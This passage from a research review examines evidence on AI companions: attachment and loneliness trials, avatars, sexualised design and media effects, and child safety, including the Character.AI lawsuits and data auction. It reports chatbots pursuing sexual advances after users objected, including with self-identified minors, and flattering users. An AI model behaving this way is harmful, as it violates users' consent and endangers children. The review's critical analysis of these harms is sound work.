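After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had grown slightly bored with the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the relationship-avoiding ones. The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood more than the others immediately after a chat, but this benefit shrank too.

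Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and also grew faster. Interest in future AI companionship was about 6 points higher at the end. Yet participants felt less understood by their AI as the month went on, which one wouldn't expect in a deepening friendship.

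The researchers also classified participants by how their ratings changed. Most people's liking and wanting moved in the same direction, but 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. The estimate is one more for every 11 people when those using the relationship-seeking AI discuss emotional topics and those using the relationship-avoiding AI discuss politics.

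Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because they imply that about 21% of people with the relationship-avoiding versions showed the pattern, compared with about 25% of those with the friendly ones. Much of it must come from ordinary fluctuations in people's answers, or from regular use of any chatbot. Sadness also rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and being sad that a conversation is over is much milder than emotional dependence. The trial is good evidence that friendliness increases attachment, but it recorded only an early warning sign of dependence.

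At the end, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to their AI. They were about as likely to do so with the cold versions as with the friendly ones, so this behavioural test supports the study's account less than participants' own ratings do.

A month with a relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. At most, that would move an average person up or down past about 2% of other people. Unlike the result from Guingrich and Graziano's small trial, this one is precise enough to rule out all but tiny average effects of friendliness over a month.

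People who discussed their own lives with the AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, those who debated politics did better, while those who discussed personal matters did no worse. Personal conversations may therefore have failed to bring a benefit rather than caused harm. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because the researchers didn't assign people to the separate group at random.

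The trial also changed how people saw AI. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people with relationship-seeking versions rated their AI 14 points higher than people with relationship-avoiding versions did, though participants on average still saw theirs as more of a tool. People with relationship-seeking versions also rated AI in general 11 points higher on how conscious it seems and 5 points higher on whether it really is conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on ratings of whether AI really is conscious. Most people still thought AI wasn't conscious, but the shift gives some support to Mustafa Suleyman's fear that human-like design will persuade people that it is.

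### Heavy users and people who choose to use AI

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is probably the trial's most quoted finding, but it is a correlation. A participant who became lonely during the trial might have started using ChatGPT more as a result. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more appealing also scored higher on dependence and problematic use, but their trust could be a cause or a result of these problems.

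Heavy use could be more than a symptom, even though the versions people received at random made no difference. The researchers asked people to chat for only five minutes a day, which could be harmless even if two hours a day isn't. To find out, they would have to ask some people, chosen at random, to chat for much longer, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse if the researchers expected it to do harm.

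The same trial did find one effect of the assigned topics. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues. Shi and colleagues report how the answers changed:

| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose an AI, start | Would choose an AI, end | Would choose a human, start | Would choose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
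| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift. In the earlier experiments, even five minutes of conversation made a difference. Afterwards, 70% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. People also found the AI more supportive than they had expected, whichever they had chosen, while those who had wanted a human got less support from one than they had hoped for.

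A defender could say that people learned a chatbot can be good to talk to, and that going back to something good is not dependence. A critic would point to the fall in the share who would choose a human, since a good chatbot does not make one's friends worse listeners. But these are stated intentions, and Shi and colleagues did not record whom people turned to afterwards.

People who already have a companion may bond with a new chatbot differently from beginners. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Their opinion of their own companion strongly predicted their opinion of Study Bot. This suggests that part of the relationship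 comes from users' own habits and expectations. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how companion use affects loneliness.

### Studies lasting a year

Two studies surveyed the same people repeatedly over about a year, without assigning anyone a chatbot. Unlike a single survey, these studies can show which change came first.

Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they report that increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness, measured with a single question about emotional isolation. But when they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected, although people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

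Elizabeth Dunn thinks loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes her as saying that chatbots can "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger, since it comes from the better measure. The broader measure may change too slowly to pick up harm within a year, or the single question may have picked up noise. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Repeated surveys also don't rule out other causes. For example, losing a job in March could lead someone to chat more by June and feel lonelier by September.

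*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and came to use them more for company and share more about themselves. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. After the researchers accounted for in-person time, the link between chatbot use and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant. They see this as consistent with chatbot use displacing time with other people.

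The results fit the opposite order nearly as well. A user might have argued with her friends, become unhappy and then turned to Character.AI. The researchers asked about time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't show that it fell after chatbot use rose. The effect they estimate is also very small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each extra standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower, a difference too small for anyone to notice.

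A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people, and this sample may have missed some of them. People who used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return for the second survey, although people with low wellbeing were more likely to. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they acknowledge that the correction can't fully make up for losing 63% of the sample. Of those who did return, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so for many people companion use is temporary.

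### How relief can leave people no better off

The short-term and long-term findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked whether people felt less lonely after using a companion. Questionnaires given at the end of a month cover life more generally, which depends on things a chat doesn't change, such as whether anyone calls at the weekend. A companion can therefore relieve loneliness each time someone uses it and still leave them just as lonely a month later.

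Repeated relief could also explain why users grow more attached. People learn that a chat makes them feel better, so they come to want the next one, even if they enjoy each one a little less. Critics add that users turn to the companion instead of a person, and so become lonelier. Companion use would then bring relief in the short term but harm in the long term. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that found a mixture of this kind.

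There is some evidence for each step from relief to attachment to fewer friends, but it comes from different groups of people. Kirk and colleagues showed that friendliness in an AI increases attachment, and found no loss of social health within a month. Shi and colleagues showed that personal conversations with an AI shift preferences away from people, but did not measure behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users saw less of other people, but couldn't show why. Nobody has followed the same users through all three steps, as critics would need to do to make their case.

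None of the trials lasting several weeks found any sign that companions give lonely people lasting help, which weakens the case for companions. The defenders' best reply is that these trials mostly recruited ordinary adults and students, not people like Vera, who has few alternatives to her chatbot. That could well explain the results, but nobody has tested it.

### Harms that these trials would miss

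Four weeks is short for a relationship, and it might take years before someone noticeably loses social skills or the friends they stopped calling. The technology also changes faster than researchers can study it. Kirk and colleagues used a model much less capable than those available in late 2026, and a companion with a better memory and more convincing conversation could have stronger effects, good or bad.

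Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If a companion caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of seeing no cases, but an app with ten million users would cause a thousand. Trials also protect their participants in ways that apps may not. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone a button to end a session and report harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. This is reassuring about the trial, but it is little evidence about the people in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, who were using commercial products, sometimes for hours a day.

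None of these trials studied people who had chosen a romantic companion. Most participants were talking to an assistant because researchers had asked them to, and few probably felt as attached to it as some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI feel to their companions. Researchers can't assign people to fall in love, but they could recruit people who already want a romantic companion and give half of them access immediately and the other half after three months.

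Researchers could ask a random half of existing users to stop for a while. Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in their paper on "AI deactivation" that giving up AI reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. But that result may not apply to people with an AI partner, who may grieve as Replika's users did in 2023. Researchers would need to let them cut down gradually, then follow them long enough to tell grief from lasting harm.

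## Whether animated bodies and sexual design change what users feel and do

None of the trials lasting several weeks varied whether the chatbot had a face, and none tested sexual design. They therefore don't test two common assumptions about characters like Ani, that an animated body makes users more attached than text alone would and that a sexualised character changes how users treat other people. Either could be true without the other. A moving face might deepen a lonely man's attachment without making him ruder to women, and an explicit story with no pictures might make him ruder to women without deepening his attachment.

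### The uncanny valley

The best-known theory about how people react to artificial bodies is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He suggested that robots become more appealing as they look more human, so a toy robot with a head and arms appeals more than an industrial robot. He thought that appeal then drops sharply for figures that are almost human but subtly wrong, and rises steeply again for a healthy person. This drop is the valley. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand, which can pass for real until someone shakes it. Mori also thought that movement made the valley deeper.

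Mori drew his curve without any measurements. In 2016 Maya Mathur and David Reichling asked people to rate the faces of 80 real robots and found a similar curve, in which ratings dipped for nearly human faces. But a 2015 review by Jari Kätsyri and colleagues found little support for the idea that anything nearly human is eerie. The evidence better supported the narrower idea that people dislike mismatched features, such as lifelike skin around artificial eyes.

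If that explanation is right, anime characters mostly avoid the problem, because their facial features are all equally unrealistic. A very human voice coming from a cartoon could still create a mismatch. The Tom's Guide reviewer found Ani uncomfortable, but that may have been because a cartoon was flirting with him, so his reaction is weak evidence about the uncanny valley.

In a 2019 paper, Leon Ciechanowski and colleagues compared a text chatbot with one whose avatar read the answers aloud. People who used the text version reported less eeriness and fewer negative feelings. The experiment was small and today's avatars are much better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a body always makes a chatbot more attractive.

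### What a face or voice adds to text

In 2007 Nick Yee, Jeremy Bailenson and Kathryn Rickertsen combined 25 studies comparing computer interfaces with and without a humanlike face. Adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results. The effect was larger in questionnaire answers than in behaviour, and adding a face made more difference than animating it realistically. The faces were crude and none belonged to a companion that people had known for months, so the figure is only a starting point for judging Ani's effect.

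A face may make people confide less. In a 2006 experiment by Bailenson and others, pairs of people talked by video, by voice alone, or through an abstract shape that changed with their facial expressions. They disclosed least about themselves on video. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, text users also disclosed more than voice users, but voice made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence.

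Fear of being judged is one possible reason. Gale Lucas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more willing to open up to an animated interviewer when they believed it was automated than when they believed a person was operating it. An avatar that seems to watch its user might bring back some of that fear. Users could then feel closer to a companion with a face but still share their most shameful secrets only by text.

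People can become attached to robots they can't converse with and to chatbots that have no body. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) mentions an example of each. Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services since 2015 for AIBO robot dogs that nobody can repair, and one head priest has performed them for nearly 900 of the dogs. In 2025 a woman in Okayama held a wedding with a persona she had created on ChatGPT. These cases don't show how much a body adds for someone who can already converse with an AI.

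Hamada and Gu think researchers still need to measure how avatars affect users, and have built a tool for this called Deskmate. It adds an avatar to a commercial voice chatbot and moves the avatar's mouth in response to the sound. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one or a moving one, while the chatbot stays the same. The tool has worked with ChatGPT and Grok, but Hamada and Gu have not yet tested the avatar's effect on users.

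The conversations would still differ. If people speak more warmly to a face, the chatbot will answer more warmly, and they may become attached to the answers. Deskmate would measure the combined effect of the body and the conversation, which is what matters to someone choosing an app. To isolate the body's effect, researchers would have to play everyone the same recordings, which would prevent real conversation.

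Without such experiments, most of the evidence about companions with bodies comes from users' own accounts. *If I Can See You* (2026) interviewed people recruited on Reddit, including users of Ani, about companions with a virtual body in the space around the user. Twelve described their companion as a close friend and five described the relationship as romantic. These users can explain what they hope a body would add, but they might be wrong about how it would affect them.

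Features meant to create closeness can also backfire. In a US sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that companion-like behaviour didn't make chatbots seem more human or more emotionally trustworthy. Women rated these chatbots as less likeable and less human, while men's ratings showed no significant effect. When a chatbot made claims about its relationship with the user, every rating fell. The study tested behaviour rather than appearance, and people who seek out a companion may welcome what others find presumptuous.

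Sexual behaviour by a chatbot also drives some users away. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found 800 relevant cases among 35,105 negative reviews of Replika, or about 2.3%, though negative reviews can't show how common such cases were among all users. Users described unsolicited advances that continued after they objected, and many felt uncomfortable or violated, particularly if they had wanted a friend or something like a therapist. These reviews show that sexual design can destroy the trust that attachment depends on, so a company can't assume that adding it will make every user more attached.

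### Three predictions about behaviour towards people

Critics of sexualised characters usually predict that users who get used to ordering a character about, or ignoring its wishes, will become more likely to treat people the same way. Kuznetsova, in a commentary published by the Harvard Kennedy School, fears that some men will practise violating boundaries with AI partners and that AI dating could be "pornography on steroids". McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible No More* that role-playing rape or incest with a chatbot can desensitise users and serve as rehearsal for abuse of women and girls.

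Others predict substitution, in which someone who can act out an aggressive or selfish fantasy with software has less reason to impose it on a person. If they are right, removing the software could increase harm.

A third prediction, separation, is that users keep the fantasy apart from the rest of their lives, so it doesn't change how they live. Similarly, most people who enjoy crime novels don't become more likely to commit crimes. If separation is right, sexualised characters are harmless to other people, but not useful in the way they would be under substitution.

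The same product could do all three to different users. Rehearsal could also be good for people, if what they practise is good. *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which men who completed a guided simulation reported less loneliness and less sexual distress over three months. The therapists designed the simulation to teach dating skills, whereas Ani's users learn from its levels that they can unlock lingerie through conversation. The experiment is therefore evidence that practice with AI can change people, but weaker evidence that all such practice helps them.

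### Experiments with virtual women and video games

Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on older media. Stanford Magazine's *Virtual Lookers and Losers* describes an experiment that Jesse Fox, who worked at Stanford's virtual reality laboratory, published with Bailenson in 2009. In it, 43 men and 40 women met a virtual woman who wore either revealing or conservative clothes and either looked back at them or mostly didn't. Fox and Bailenson then measured participants' sexism and acceptance of rape myths, which are false beliefs that blame victims for rape.

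People expressed more sexism and accepted more rape myths after meeting either a revealingly dressed woman who held their gaze or a conservatively dressed one who avoided it. These women fit the stereotypes of the "vamp" and the "virgin", while the other two combinations of dress and gaze went against stereotype. If the result holds for AI companions, dressing Ani more conservatively wouldn't necessarily help, and a demure, obedient housewife character might do as much damage.

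In a later experiment, reported in *The embodiment of sexualized virtual selves* (Fox, Bailenson and Tricase, 2013), 86 women wore a virtual body instead of meeting one. Each saw herself in a virtual mirror with either a sexualised or a modest body, and either her own face or a stranger's. When the women later wrote down their thoughts, those who had worn a sexualised body mentioned their bodies more often, an average of 0.86 times against 0.27 for those who had worn a modest one. Clothing explained about 8% of the variation that other factors in the analysis didn't (a partial eta squared of .08).

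The study's evidence on rape myths is weaker than accounts of it often suggest. Clothing made no overall difference to how far women accepted rape myths. Women who saw their own face on a sexualised body scored 1.95 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the 1.54 of women who saw a stranger's face on one. But their score didn't differ significantly from that of women in modest bodies with either face. Each group had only 19 to 25 women, so the pattern could easily change in a larger study.

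*Sexualized Avatars Lead to Women's Self-Objectification and Acceptance of Rape Myths* (2014) reports two further experiments, which supported Fox's concern, as its title indicates. According to BuzzFeed News, one took place in the online world Second Life, without virtual reality equipment. Fox stressed to BuzzFeed News that the research was at an early stage. The experiments concern how women see themselves and other women when they control a sexualised figure, so they are more relevant to a woman who designs an avatar of herself for an app than to a man who talks to Ani.

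The best evidence for rehearsal in games comes from a study of behaviour. In *Effects of sexualized video games on online sexual harassment*, Burnay, Bushman and Larøi had 211 Belgian students play a fighting game for 15 minutes, with female characters in either swimsuits or modest clothes. The students then chose jokes to send to a partner in what appeared to be a separate study of humour. Eight of the choices included a sexist joke, and the partner, who worked for the researchers, complained each time a student sent one.

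Students who had played with the swimsuit characters sent a woman about 2.5 sexist jokes on average, compared with 1.8 for the others. This moderate difference of 0.44 standard deviations appeared among both female and male players, but the game had no significant effect on the jokes they sent to men. The woman objected to the jokes, so the task measured something close to what critics fear: a willingness to continue after a woman says she dislikes it. But the researchers supplied the jokes, and they measured the effect only minutes after the game, which is too soon to show a lasting change in character.

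Larger collections of evidence give critics less support. In *Does sexualization in video games cause harm in players?*, Ferguson, Sauer and colleagues combined 15 studies of sexism or misogyny, with 15,938 participants in total. The correlation between sexualised games and sexism or misogyny was r = .040, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across ten studies with 2,010 participants, the correlation with lower wellbeing or body dissatisfaction was .082. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

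A correlation of .040 means that sexualised content accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences in sexism between players. Based on the published significance level (p = .070), the true correlation plausibly lies between about zero and .08. Even .08 would be a small effect for any one person, though it could add up across millions of players. Ferguson, quoted by PsyPost, sees the findings as part of a cycle in which people blame media for social problems, and says that "fiction rarely causes social problems."

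Karsay, Knoll and Matthes (2017), in *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification*, reached a less reassuring result about how people see themselves. Across 50 studies, people who used more sexualising media tended to see themselves more as objects, with a correlation of .19. The link was stronger for games and online media than for television. Sexualised media could therefore affect how people feel about their own bodies more than how they regard women, which is the effect that defenders and critics mostly argue about.

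### Sex dolls and pornography

Sex dolls resemble AI companions more than fighting games do, because their owners use them as partners. Harper, Lievesley and colleagues say in *Development and validation of a measure of attitudes towards sex doll ownership* (2025) that there is little evidence linking ownership to sexual aggression. In one comparison of 158 owners with 135 non-owners, the owners scored lower on inclination towards sexual aggression but were more likely to regard women as unknowable.

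Another survey, of 217 doll owners, compared those who treated their doll as a partner with those who treated it as a sex toy. The partner group was moderately more hostile to women, and more of them said that using the doll had changed their attitudes to women. These results cast doubt on the assumption that a relationship with an artificial partner must be healthier than using it purely for sex. But men who already resent women may be more likely to want a doll as a partner, so the survey can't show that the dolls made them hostile.

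In a study described by PsyPost, men with more hostile attitudes toward women were more interested in sex with robots. Ani may attract such men too.

The evidence on pornography doesn't settle the matter either. Harper and colleagues say that meta-analyses don't support a link between pornography and sexual aggression, but acknowledge that other researchers still argue for one. Defenders of substitution point to countries such as the Czech Republic, where reported rape didn't rise after pornography became legal, though much else changed there at the same time.

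### What carries over to a character that answers

Like these older media, companions show users a sexualised and often stereotyped figure, and the experiments show that this can briefly affect what people think or do. They also suggest that attention matters. *Increased Cognitive Load during Video Game Play Reduces Rape Myth Acceptance* found that among 300 US students who had seen sexualised characters, a more demanding game led to less acceptance of rape myths and less hostile sexism. A busy player may hardly notice how a character is dressed, while a companion's user has little to do except attend to the character, so results from games could understate the effect of companions.

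Other differences are harder to assess. Unlike a swimsuited fighter in a video game, an AI companion can remember yesterday's argument, agree with a user's complaints about women and change its behaviour to please him. This gives him far more chance to practise a way of treating someone. A companion can also argue, refuse or encourage him to apologise to his wife, which a doll can't do. The effect could be larger than that of games, for better or worse, depending on how the company writes the character.

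The length and frequency of use matter too. Fifteen minutes with a game might give someone an idea that fades within hours, while talking to the same companion every evening could form a habit. It could equally become routine and lose its influence. We can't tell which from Ferguson's correlations or Fox's experiments, so it would be a mistake to quote r = .040 as the likely effect of Ani.

### Direct evidence from AI

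There is very little direct evidence on sexualised AI companions. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies of chatbots and found only 12 that dealt with violence against women and girls. Six of these concerned Replika alone, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier. With so few studies, it is hard to say whether these characters are dangerous or safe.

Experiments with ordinary AI show that how people treat it can carry over to how they treat other people. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, analysed 83,411 decisions by 4,171 participants and found that dealing with cooperative or uncooperative bots affected how people then behaved towards other people. In other preregistered studies, people who had worked with an AI partner became more demanding and judged an unrelated person's work more harshly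 than people who thought their partner was human. These results are evidence against a complete separation between how people treat AI and how they treat each other, at least over short periods, but they concern cooperation and manners rather than sex.

Some effects may come from making AI seem human, whether or not it is sexualised. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes research led by Hye-young Kim in which more humanlike AI led people to treat humans worse. According to PsyPost, the proposed mechanism is that people start to group emotionally capable machines with humans, and because they still think machines have less of a mind, their view of humans falls slightly. If this theory is right, a warm companion that isn't sexualised could have the same effect as Ani.

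In two experiments with 2,065 participants, humanlike chatbots strengthened a sexist belief among conservative women, a group few critics have in mind (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women*). Trinity College Dublin (2025) reports an experiment in which participants exploited AI agents labelled as female. It also describes evidence that people apply existing gender stereotypes to machines, so a man who bullies Ani may already treat women the same way.

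The most plausible effect may be that users become impatient with their partners rather than contemptuous of them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies, including one in which people talked to an AI every other day for three weeks. Flattering AI made dealing with people feel like more work. A character that flatters and arouses its user might have a stronger effect, though the studies didn't test one.

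Some of the young adults with romantic companions in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) similarly came to expect a future partner to be obedient, or to give as much emotional support as the AI did. Others said they had learned to be better partners themselves. *The AI Amplifier Effect* also found people comparing human partners with an AI ideal, which helped some of them clarify their feelings about the human relationship. Rehearsal with an AI could explain both the expectation of obedience and the reported improvement. But interviews can't show what these people would have expected without an AI partner, and some of them might always have wanted to be obeyed.

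The companion trial by Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on relationships, but people who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Researchers who look only at the average could therefore miss changes among those who see the chatbot as most human.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the three predictions by recruiting adults who already want a sexual AI companion and randomly assigning them to one of four groups for at least three months. The first group would get a sexualised character that always agrees. The second would get the same character, but it would sometimes refuse and would end the scene if the user persisted. The third would get an equally warm character with no sexual content, and the fourth would get no companion until the study ended.

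| Comparison | Rehearsal predicts | Substitution predicts | Separation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees, against waiting | More disrespect towards people | Less disrespect | No difference |
| Always agrees, against sometimes refuses | More disrespect if it always agrees | Less disrespect if it satisfies the fantasy better | No difference |
| Always agrees, against no sexual content | More disrespect if it always agrees | Less disrespect if it always agrees | No difference |
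| Third month, against first | A growing difference | A benefit that lasts while use continues | No change |

The researchers should measure how participants treat people who don't know which group the participants are in. They could use the joke task with a partner who objects, ask participants to judge a woman's work and a man's, and ask participants' human partners about respect and pressure at home. They could also give half the users of each character an animated body and the other half only its voice, which would show whether the avatar strengthens attachment or any change in behaviour.

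The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Burnay and colleagues found, a trial needs about 80 people in each group. For a difference as small as Ferguson's average, it needs about 2,450. A small trial that found no difference would not support separation. To support it, researchers would have to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the true difference is smaller.

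The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a trial of whether a chatbot's perceived gender changes what people believe about women and men, and whether any change affects how they help or harm others. The researchers planned to track these effects over several months of 2026. Their methods would also suit a study of sexualised characters, which this project isn't about.

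Even a trial with 10,000 participants couldn't measure the effect on rape or domestic violence, because few participants would commit either within three months and fewer would admit it. To study those crimes, researchers would have to compare places where sexualised companions became available at different times, or periods before and after they became available. They would face the same difficulty as research on pornography in the Czech Republic.

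## Whether children can be protected while adults keep access

Mill excluded children from his argument against interfering in private choices, and nearly everyone in this debate does the same. Altman promised erotica only to verified adults, and few defenders of adult choice think a 13-year-old should have an AI girlfriend that undresses. People disagree about whether companies can keep children away from sexual companions, whether children should also lose access to companions that aren't sexual, and how much privacy adults should give up so that companies can identify children.

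### Sewell Setzer, Meta and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a breakdown closely tied to Setzer's sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. According to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, she alleged that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. Character.AI settled her case and several others in early 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

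The case is strong evidence that a 14-year-old could have a sexual relationship with a commercial chatbot, and most people would object to that regardless of what happened afterwards. It is much weaker evidence about how often AI companions contribute to suicide. Teenagers already in distress may seek out a chatbot, and an app with millions of young users will have some who take their own lives for other reasons.

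Meta's leaked rules had allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children, so Meta couldn't call such chats a failure of its safeguards, as a company could with Setzer's conversations. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. A month later the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect young users of companion chatbots. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* describes the inquiry as part of the pressure behind OpenAI's age checks.

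Character.AI took the most drastic step, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. It limited their daily chat time until then. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling its measures "more conservative than our peers". Character.AI filed for bankruptcy less than a year later, on 12 October 2026. Losing its youngest users may have hurt the business, but the company also had lawsuits to settle, so the bankruptcy doesn't prove that a companion company can't survive without children.

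The bankruptcy put users' old conversations up for sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included discussion of subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and the company had given some users risk scores. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data on request.

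On 2 December Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm less than three weeks old, as the winning bidder for its platform, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a $20 million deal that includes a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that the platform is being sold to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running. It also says that no accounts belonging to under-18s, or data from those accounts, will transfer. The court planned to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

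That exclusion protects only users whom Character.AI has identified as children. If a 15-year-old claimed to be 20 and the company never found out, the new owner will get that child's chats along with the adults' chats.

### How heavily children rely on AI

Common Sense Media found that 72% of US teenagers have used an AI companion, but it defined the term broadly, so the figure probably overstates how many use apps like Character.AI. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with general chatbots. About a third of the survey's 1,060 participants also came from an opt-in panel, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

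Another result from the survey is a better indicator of reliance. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that 33% of the teenagers who used companions had at least once chosen one over a person for an important or serious conversation. That is about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed (0.33 × 0.72). Many may have done it only once, perhaps because it was late at night.

Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 for its census. Of the 24% who used AI daily, 42% said they would find it hard to go a month without it, or about one in ten of all the children surveyed. Only 11% of daily users said it would be "very hard".

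The 42% figure doesn't measure dependence on companions, because the census counted search summaries, image generators and Grammarly as AI, and many children probably had homework in mind. Of those who used AI for homework every day, 28% said they had trouble starting or finishing it without AI. Zimmermann's *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* presents the 42% as one of the first measurements of dependency in the children who use AI most, but children might give the same answer if they just found AI useful, as they would a calculator in a maths test.

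In the census, 56% of children said they would first discuss their feelings or personal problems with a trusted adult, 32% with a friend and 5% with a chatbot. The chatbot figure rose to 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10. Among daily AI users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than monthly or never. As with adults, a single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

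Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, surveyed about 2,850 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France who had used a chatbot, for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Only 14% of the French teenagers frequently used one for company, less than half the share in the other two countries. Among the American teenagers, boys were more likely than girls to use one frequently for company (39% against 24%) and to think a chatbot could be a friend (46% against 33%).

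Daily users answered very differently from the rest:

| US teenagers who agreed, about the chatbot they use most | Daily users | Less frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| "I think of chatbot as a real person" | 46% | 18% |
| We have developed a close relationship | 49% | 17% |
| It helps me feel less lonely | 57% | 27% |
| It is easier or more comfortable than a real person | 65% | 36% |

It's hard to believe that nearly half of daily users literally think ChatGPT is a person. Some probably meant that they talk to it as if it were one, and others may have agreed with whatever statement they were given. But even if the true figures are half as high, many teenagers treat a general-purpose chatbot as a companion, so a law that covers only companion apps would miss them.

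### What teenagers say about their companions

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched Reddit for teenagers' accounts of overreliance. They began with 895,600 posts, filtered them by keyword, and had an AI model judge which were probably by someone aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage matched the reference labels, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found. Nobody verified any writer's age. The final collection had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

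About 44% of the posts described problems such as guilt, trouble at school or loss of control. That percentage can't be generalised to all teenagers, because the researchers searched for words connected with attachment and distress. The individual accounts are more useful. One writer used a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. Another had a panic attack when they woke up and found the site down. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

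Several users wrote about sexual behaviour from AI characters that they hadn't asked for. One had set up a character as a parent, and it kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a character that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language and unwanted contact in the story. They weren't looking for sexual chatbots, whereas parents tend to worry about teenagers who are. A content filter would have helped these users more than a warning against seeking out sexual content.

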